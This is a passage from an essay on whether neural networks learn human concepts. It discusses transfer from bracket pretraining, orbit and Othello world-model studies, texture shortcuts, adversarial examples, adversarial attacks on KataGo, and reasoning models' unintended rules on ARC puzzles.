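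The largest model, which had a billion weights, was first trained on about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of crossing brackets. It then needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, including the brackets, to predict English as well as a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English alone, a saving of 33%. In tests with a smaller model, the brackets helped more than the same amount of additional English. Unlike the additional English, they also made the model better at preferring grammatical sentences, such as "Only Bill would ever complain", to ungrammatical ones, such as "Even Bill would ever complain".

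Hu and colleagues used better controls than the earlier studies. Training first on random strings made the model worse at predicting English than skipping that step, so the brackets did not help merely by setting the weights to a better scale. The researchers also made imitations of the bracket data that matched how often single symbols, pairs or triples occur but ignored the bracket rule. These helped less than the real brackets, so the rule itself contributed something, although the gap narrowed as the imitations matched more of the statistics.

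A transformer's attention mechanism consists of many separate heads. Hu and colleagues then identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, and switched off the other half after the model had learned English. The model predicted English best with all its heads. But with only the half that mattered most for brackets, it did much better than with a random half, and also better than with the half that mattered less. The model was therefore reusing heads that it had developed for brackets.

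*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) found that training on music also prepares transformers for language. It attributes this to attention weights that track distant dependencies and recognise hierarchies. Notes form phrases and sections much as words form clauses and paragraphs, and a theme may return after a long development, just as a verb may have to agree with a distant subject. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation that the experiments do not prove.

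If this interpretation is right, a set of procedures transfers between tasks that share no subject matter. One example is finding an earlier item that has not yet been paired with a later one, whether that item is a bracket, a theme or the subject of a sentence. If a single internal state marked unpaired items in all these cases, it would represent a very abstract concept. The concept would also count as human by Freiesleben's definition, because linguists talk about dependencies. However, one attention head can perform several functions, so the reuse of heads does not show that the model has such a state.

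### How far the rival explanations go

Defenders of the argument from transfer can reply that meaningless data usually provide a smaller or different benefit than meaningful data. Several results support this reply. Pretraining on random labels helped networks learn faster but often didn't make them more accurate in the end. Neyshabur and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy on clip art from 58% to 74%, and that much of this advantage disappeared when they scrambled the pictures.

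The summaries show the same difference. On the news articles and a set of basketball reports, where summaries are long, nonsense provided on average 95% of the gain that T5 got from real text. On two data sets with summaries of around 30 words, it provided only 37%. On one of these, which asks for a short summary of many film reviews, the same exercises led to a score of 19.2 with Wikipedia text and 15.7 with nonsense, so real language contributed something that copying could not replace.

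But the reply does not work in every case. For the retina photographs, the gain was small, and scale alone provided most of it. The brackets, which have no subject matter, were more useful at the start of training than the same amount of English. They made up less than 3% of the data, though, and the model still had to learn every word and fact from the rest.

Freiesleben's conclusion therefore still holds. The results on clip art and on the random halves of ImageNet are hard to explain unless the networks had learned visual features that are useful beyond one data set. But the size of a transfer benefit is a poor guide to how much a network has learned about the world, because scale, low-level statistics and general procedures also contribute to it. Researchers have to subtract those contributions before they can draw a conclusion about concepts.

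### What a decisive test would require

A test could do this subtraction for one concept at a time. Suppose a network has learned to recognise vehicles and we suspect it has the concept of a wheel. We would fine-tune it on a few examples of a new task that depends on wheels, such as telling carts from sledges. We would also fine-tune it on an equally difficult task that uses similar pictures but does not depend on wheels, such as telling wooden sledges from metal ones. The invented figures below show what we would expect if the benefit came from the concept.

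| Starting point | Accuracy on wheel task | Accuracy on matched task |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60% | 60% |
| Pretrained network | 80% | 62% |
| Pretrained network without its supposed "wheel" part | 62% | 62% |
| Pretrained network without a random part of the same size | 79% | 61% |

Pretraining should help on tasks that share the concept but hardly at all on matched tasks that do not. If accuracy rose to 80% on both kinds of task, better-scaled weights or general edge detectors would explain the result as well as a shared concept would. The specific benefit should then disappear when we remove the supposed concept, but not when we remove something else of the same size. This removal test corresponds to Freiesleben's condition of functional role, and it requires that we can remove one concept without damaging others.

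The timing of the removal also matters. If we remove the part before fine-tuning, the network may relearn the concept from the new examples, so we should use few of them. If we remove it afterwards, it may have acquired other functions during fine-tuning. We would also need a control like the one in which Yosinski and colleagues returned layers to their original task, because otherwise a failure to transfer might only mean that we had separated units that depend on each other.

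None of these experiments meets all the requirements. Hu and colleagues come closest, because they tested imitations of the bracket data and removed attention heads. But they had no matched task on which the brackets should not help, and their results suggest that it would be hard to find one. The brackets also improved the model's handling of word forms, although the heads most important for word forms seemed to lie outside the half that it had developed for brackets. Removing the heads showed that the model used them for English, but did not show that the 33% saving would disappear without them. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe is a related method that examines how a network generalises from small new data sets.

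A network could pass the whole test without settling premise 3, because it could tell carts from sledges just by detecting dark, round shapes near the ground. The test would need to include tasks that this substitute fails, such as recognising a cartwheel hanging on a wall. Passing would also not show that the concept was necessary.

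## Networks that predict orbits and board games

Researchers can test premise 3 most directly where they already know which concepts describe the data. In a simulated solar system, these are positions, velocities, masses and the force of gravity. In a board game, they are the board and the rules. A network that receives only a list of positions or moves may or may not learn to represent these concepts.

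### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues designed their inductive bias probe to test which regularities a trained network relies on when it has little new data. In the walk on five positions, for example, they give each position a random label, such as "yes" for positions 1 and 4 and "no" for the others. They fine-tune the network on 100 move histories, each with the label of its final position, and then record the labels it predicts for other histories. R and RLR both end at position 2, so a network that relies on position should predict the same label for both. The researchers repeat this with 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time.

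In a game with many possible boards, some states never appear among the labelled examples, so no answer for them is right or wrong. Vafa and colleagues therefore don't score accuracy. They score whether the answers follow the state:

- Respecting state: R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)). This is how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state.
- Distinguishing state: D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)). This is how often it gives different answers to two inputs in different states.

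Here m(x) is the fine-tuned network's answer to input x, and φ(x) is the true state. A network that always answers "yes" respects state perfectly but never distinguishes states, so both scores are needed. The researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

Most other studies use an ordinary probe, a small model trained to read a given quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe's success can depend on how the network encodes that quantity. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it compares only the network's answers.

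### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position from these records, which totaled 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last known position.

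An orbit's state consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the researchers used a version of the probe that compares the network with a reference model given the true state. After fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They also tested the network's predictions of force. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is F = G m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the recorded points in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a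 set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions. Each sample led to a different formula. Three of the five formulas left out distance, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force depends only on one of the masses.

For comparison, the researchers gave the true state to a very simple model that estimates the force at a new point from the two most similar points in its training data. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient for a model that already had the right quantities.

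Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search for formulas returns unstable results whenever the numbers follow no simple formula. So the five laws are better evidence that the network had no simple force law than that it had several.

Force is also a problematic test because the force on a small planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that predicts positions has no use for it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. These points reveal the effect of the masses, leaving only the distance to account for. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. The formula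 was again wrong, because it ignored one of the masses and made the force fall exponentially with distance.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word in a vocabulary. Each word is represented by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

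The trained network predicted orbits almost perfectly, but its embeddings gave only a rough map of space. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from its embedding, the fit was mediocre (R² about 0.86), and a circular orbit drawn from the embeddings broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without accurate distances cannot calculate a force that depends on distance, but acknowledge that the network might store the map in a form that their linear method misses.

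In small experiments with simple waves, halving the number of bins reduced the map's error by a factor of about 2.5. Doubling the amount of data reduced it by a factor of about 2.2, but with 7,000 bins this benefit shrank as the data grew.

With continuous coordinates, a network doesn't need to learn a map, because nearby positions are already nearby numbers. Vafa's team had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because errors built up. When a network predicts several steps ahead, it works from its own earlier predictions, and small errors can grow until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu's team added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for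 every amount of data they tried.

Even then, what the network represented depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force only approximately (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9). Results for intermediate lengths fell in between.

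Force is useful to a network that has only a planet's last two positions, because the network can predict the next one by continuing in a straight line and adding only the force's effect. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the sun's pull at that distance is 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. Its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is its true next position.

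A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Longer contexts gave lower prediction errors because, Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than calculating from the last two points. The network with the most accurate representation of force was therefore not the best predictor.

Their setting is easier than the original one in that it has a single planet and a fixed sun whose pull is equally strong in every system. In Vafa's data the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, so a context of two positions would not have been enough to predict the next one. A network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the sun pulls.

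The evidence also consists entirely of probes. Liu and colleagues did not change the encoded force to see whether the predictions changed too, so in Freiesleben's terms the evidence supports coactivation but not functional role. Part of the result may be a side effect of accurate prediction. In the example above, we can calculate the force from the last two positions and the next one by addition and subtraction, so a linear probe might recover it from any network that predicts well. This can't be the whole explanation, because it fails where a planet swings quickly around the sun between two records, and it would apply equally to the network with 100 positions, where the probes recovered force much less well.

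The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that a network cannot learn the law without built-in assumptions like these. This claim is stronger than the evidence, which shows only that certain networks did not learn the law under certain kinds of training.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that physical concepts can help with prediction without being necessary for it. The study kept the 7,000 bins and the task of predicting the next position, but also trained the network to output physical quantities. Training it to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved its forecasts, even though the network did not use that output to make them. However, outputting these quantities more accurately did not always make long forecasts more reliable, so a quantity can be easy to read from a network that does not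 use it well.

### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. Beckmann and Queloz point out that one move can flip discs in several directions at once. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square.

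In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of squares, such as "A4", without the rules or any information about a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without any games that started with a particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this makes a lookup table an implausible explanation. Some boards from the removed games may still have appeared in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the sequences themselves did not.

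Li and colleagues then trained probes to detect whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. This is less likely because nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

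Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry. They found that the network encodes each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. Linear probes using these categories were right up to 99.6% of the time. They see this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto networks, though "mine" and "yours" are also familiar human concepts.

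Both teams also tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the encoded colour of one disc and compared the predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against those legal moves, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors versus 2.59). Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results just by adding a fixed pattern of activity for "mine" or "yours" (0.10 errors versus 2.72). The board therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, coactivation and functional role.

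*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that its output depends on these representations in certain positions. This suggests that a network can go beyond rules of thumb about the current position. The result isn't evidence that networks infer the board from moves, because Leela receives the board as input.

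### Many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. Neither step seems to follow the rules as a person would state them.

A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, presents evidence that the network uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The researchers also found 610 units that were active almost exactly when the board contained one of a few patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off such units in layers 3 to 6 lowered the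 probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Other units mainly tracked how many moves the players had made, which is useful because corner squares are seldom legal early in a game.

The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. Commenters on the report doubted that a transformer could do much better. Following a game move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel.

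Nanda and colleagues also found that the network has a way to predict legal moves without using its internal board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network appears to use both methods.

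People understand trapping a line of discs as one idea that applies anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT seems to have separate detectors for different places on the board. If so, it has the concept of a board position but may lack the general concept of trapping, although its moves are almost always legal.

### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to networks of five designs, each trained on Othello or on the five-position walk. Apart from the transformer, all of them pass an internal state from one step to the next. In the walk, every network's top prediction was always legal, and in Othello it was legal at least 99.2% of the time. The probe scores were much lower:

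| Network | Walk: R-IB | Walk: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (simple recurrent network) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM (recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

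The transformer had the lowest scores of the pretrained networks on the walk. This fits the theory, since only the other designs have to carry the position from one step to the next. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not make the transformer's predictions on new tasks more similar when different move sequences led to the same board, and it made predictions for different boards harder to tell apart. However, the Othello test used only the first ten moves of games.

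To find out what the networks relied on instead, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board from the moves. When it got the board wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They concluded that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

To check this, the researchers split the score for distinguishing states by whether the states in a pair had the same legal moves. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five designs scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both tasks. On the walk, for example, the networks tended to treat positions 2, 3 and 4 alike, where the same moves are legal.

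Another of their experiments suggests that the networks retain more of the board than this. The researchers trained networks to report throughout a game whether there were more black or white discs. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. The legal moves reveal little about who has more discs, so the pretrained network was probably using information about the board itself.

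These results are compatible with those of Li and Nanda, because a network can use a representation of the board to predict moves and still not rely on it when learning arbitrary new labels. In Boge's terms, the representation is then a functional concept proxy, which serves as a concept in some tasks but not in others.

### Could the tests have missed the concepts?

Fine-tuning may fail to reveal a concept that a network has, because the network can fit the new examples in some other way. Arbitrary labels make this more likely. A skilled Othello player who saw 100 lists of moves marked "yes" or "no" might never guess that the marks depended on the board.

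Vafa and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small test of three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force on it at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the missing numbers. Most of the results were poor. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they failed to apply a concept that they had, at least in some sense.

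This objection is weaker for the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces, using thousands of solar systems, and it still did badly. Liu and colleagues analyzed only the same network's embeddings of positions, so a later layer may contain some representation of force. But if that representation does not help the network learn to predict forces, it does little of what a concept of force should do.

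The orbit network is also tiny by current standards, though in Othello both small and large networks represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models, some of them far larger than Othello-GPT. More weights might even reduce the need for compact concepts. The researchers who found the local rules suspect that Othello-GPT could memorise so many of them because it is too large for its task. These Othello results do not show what a much larger network would learn from orbits.

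The most convincing objection is that the task did not require the concept of force. The network only had to continue orbits, and ellipses are enough for that. Physicists needed force because they also wanted to explain tides and falling objects. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent must have a world model only if it is good at a wide range of goals. But anyone who accepts this objection also accepts that orbits can be predicted accurately without the concept of force, which counts against premise 3.

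### What the orbit networks mean for premises 2 and 3

Neither orbit paper refutes the repaired version of premise 2, that success with limited data requires internal states that each cover many cases. Liu and colleagues' networks encoded either ellipses or forces, and both descriptions cover many different orbits. Vafa and colleagues' network supports the premise less, because its rough map of space and meaningless force formulas look more like a collection of special cases. But they tested only for Newtonian quantities, and their network had a long context, so it may have represented ellipses, as Liu's long-context network did.

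The results are worse for premise 3. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same kind of orbits, learned to represent different quantities, and the researchers' choice of context length determined which. Vafa's network also predicted orbits almost perfectly with realistic amounts of data and computing power, yet showed no sign of a usable concept of force. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that networks with such limited resources need this concept to predict well.

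Defenders of premise 3 could reply that ellipses are a human concept too, so a good predictor may still need some human concept. Kepler and Newton, for example, described the same orbits with different concepts. The experiments can't settle this weaker claim, because Liu and colleagues probed only for quantities that physicists had already named and would have missed any unnamed quantity that a network relied on.

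## What success on new cases shows

The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly but did badly on forces, so what we can conclude from a network's success depends on which new cases it can handle. New cases can come from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution), and success on each kind rules out different explanations.

### Four ways to recognise a sweater

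A high score on the training data is almost no evidence of what a network has learned, because it may have only memorised the labels, as the network that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained on shuffled labels did.

Success on new cases from the same source as the training data rules out luck and pure memorisation. If a network labels 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen new photographs correctly, its accuracy on all photographs from that source is very probably between 93% and 97%. It must have learned something that the training photographs and the new ones have in common. But that common feature could be peculiar to the source. For example, if a shop photographs all its sweaters on the same wooden table, the network could be recognising the table.

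Freiesleben's network for telling sweaters from shoes could rely on shape, on shoelaces, on a texture that people do not use or on a spurious background. Suppose we have four networks that each rely on just one of these features. We would expect roughly the following results:

| The network relies on | New photographs from the same source | Same items, backgrounds swapped | Fleece sweaters and slip-on shoes | Outline drawings |
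|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Shoelaces | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Knit texture | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Background | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

All four networks pass the in-distribution test, and each out-of-distribution test rules out only the features that it disrupts. When the backgrounds are swapped, the network that relies on them fails, but the network that relies on texture, which people do not use, still passes. To interpret a report that a network "generalises out of distribution", we therefore need to know what changed and which rival features would have failed.

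### Shortcuts and textures

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In a well-known example, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues produced this shortcut deliberately in 2016 by choosing training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow. Their example therefore shows that shortcuts are possible, but not how common they are. Freiesleben notes that researchers can often prevent shortcuts by choosing more representative data or adding altered copies of the training examples.

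In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a more widespread preference in image networks, for texture over shape. They made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, the standard image network also used in the retina study, chose it only about 22% of the time. It had learned to classify ordinary photographs well while relying mostly on texture.

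This preference can change. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The same kind of network, trained on these pictures, chose the shape about 81% of the time. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported about 87% for an image network with 22 billion weights. The claim that image networks use only texture is therefore out of date. The original result still counts against premise 3, because it shows that a network can do well on ordinary photographs without relying on shape as much as people do.

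### Features that people do not use

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, such as the panda picture that a classifier labeled a gibbon. Making one resembles training, but changes the picture instead of the weights. A program calculates how the score for "gibbon" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score.

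Changes too faint to see can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a picture is made of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a score is a weighted sum of these numbers with weights of average size 0.01. Changing every number by 0.005 in the right direction raises the score by 150,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 7.5, which can easily change the answer.

One explanation is that the network has learned nonsense that happens to work on the test set. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another in 2019, that the faint patterns are useful features of real photographs. Their experiment had five steps:

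1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures in 10 classes.
2. For each training picture, they picked a class at random and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class. A picture of a dog might now count as "cat" for the network, though people would still see a dog.
3. They gave the altered picture the new label, "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looks like pictures with random labels.
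4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network was correct about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained normally. It could hardly have learned to recognise cats from their visible shape, because the pictures labelled "cat" showed all sorts of things. They shared the faint pattern that made the first network answer "cat". Since this pattern helped the new network recognise real cats, real photographs of cats must contain something like it.

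In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in a fixed order. For example, all dogs received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would get ordinary photographs of dogs wrong. The new network was still right about 44% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that some features people do not use are predictive. Freiesleben agrees and speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. But the test photographs came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment does not show whether the faint patterns are typical of cats in general, as knit texture is of sweaters, or only of the cats in this collection. Ang Li and colleagues found in 2023 that such features were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts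 of pictures. This suggests that some of these features are less general than the first results implied.

Adversarial examples may also fool a network because it weighs its features badly. Freiesleben argues that even if the altered panda has a texture like a gibbon's, its very different shape should outweigh the texture. A network could therefore have learned the shape of a panda and still give it too little weight. In another of his examples, a small printed patch makes a classifier label any object beside it as a toaster, though the classifier may recognise the same object when the patch is absent.

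### Expert predictions with something missing

In the board game Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Beginners learn this rule on the first day and can apply it to a group of any shape. KataGo, a neural network program, plays far better than any person. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

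The attacking program is weak enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups while the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

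This failure, like that of the child who cannot yet add negative numbers, suggests a mere functional concept proxy only if it persists after further learning. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variants of the ring. The networks seem to have learned about particular rings without learning that the rule applies to all rings.

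The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the attacking program could play KataGo any number of times to find a weakness. Nobody can search a human player this way, and people may have gaps that such a search would reveal. But a person who has lost to the ring once can usually see what went wrong, because the rule of capture already covers it. KataGo is therefore good evidence against premise 3, since it is superhuman at a hard task but apparently lacks a fully general version of a concept that every human player has.

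Masters and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in chemistry. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three other models that predict how a protein folds and where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to it. The molecule normally sits in a pocket in the protein that has room for it and attracts it. They altered the protein in the models' input so that the pocket could no longer hold the molecule. In one test they replaced the building blocks lining the pocket with the smallest one available, which removed most of the attraction. In another they used a bulky one, which filled the space.

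A chemist would expect the molecule to go elsewhere or not to attach at all. The models mostly kept placing it in the old pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. They seem to have relied more on the resemblance to known proteins than on attraction and available space. However, these models always have to place the molecule somewhere, so they could not indicate directly that it would not attach. The overlapping atoms are better evidence of a missing concept, because real atoms cannot overlap like that.

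### Right answers from unintended rules

In Go and chemistry, researchers inferred from neural networks' mistakes that the networks lacked a concept. A network can also answer correctly without having the concept, and researchers have studied this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the rules of old puzzles is not enough.

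ConceptARC is a simpler version of ARC with 480 tasks covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people, 52% for the best program from an ARC competition and 25% for the language model GPT-4.

Two years later, models had caught up with people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the tasks when it received the grids as digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour. People solved 73% on their first attempt. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

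In one task, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects from each grid, and a person wrote that rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples by accident but failed on the new grid. In another task, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the second-smallest digit among the rarest colours, which happened to give the right answer.

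When the models could also run code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, the figure was about 7%. The models' rules were more likely to mention cells, rows and numbers, while people's were more likely to mention objects and shapes.

This comparison has three limitations. A stated rule may not be the one the solver used, although Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases checked. People worked from pictures and the models from digits, which may have led the models to state rules about digits. Finally, about 19% of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge. If all of these had been unintended or wrong, people's figure would have been 26% instead of 7%, about the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true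 difference could be considerably smaller than the reported one.

A later experiment by the same team supports the suspicion about digits. The team replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1, which leaves every puzzle unchanged. They tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, on public puzzles with a medium amount of reasoning. Its accuracy on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. Part of the model's success therefore depended on the use of digits, which is irrelevant to the puzzles, though most of its accuracy remained without them.

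### What near-perfect scores settle

Newer models score much higher on these tests. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, reported a verified score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's September 2026 report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra scored 62.7% on non-public environments with the standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

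The first score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The second shows how much a score can depend on help from outside the network, since the same model failed at much of the test without it. In the first setting, the model may therefore have had the concepts it needed but had trouble keeping track of what it had already found out.

Near-perfect scores show that networks can handle unfamiliar rules. Because the environments were not public, it is also very unlikely that the models relied purely on a lookup table. But the scores do not show which concepts a model used. On a test where o3 had matched people, Beger and colleagues found that it reached many of its correct answers using unintended rules. A perfect score makes unreliable rules less likely, but a model could still have used a completely reliable rule that people would not use.

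### Potemkin understanding

When people do well on an exam, we usually accept the result as evidence that they understand the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same inference is justified for a language model only if the ways it could misunderstand the subject resemble the ways people could.

Suppose the only way people misunderstand haikus is by believing that the three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. Anyone with this belief will give the wrong definition and also write haikus of the wrong length, so asking people for the definition is enough to find out who understands haikus. But a model might give the correct definition and still accept poems with 5, 8 and 5 syllables as haikus. In that case, asking for the definition would not show whether the model understands haikus.

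In the formal version, an interpretation f assigns 1 or 0 to every possible statement or example, depending on whether it counts as a valid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

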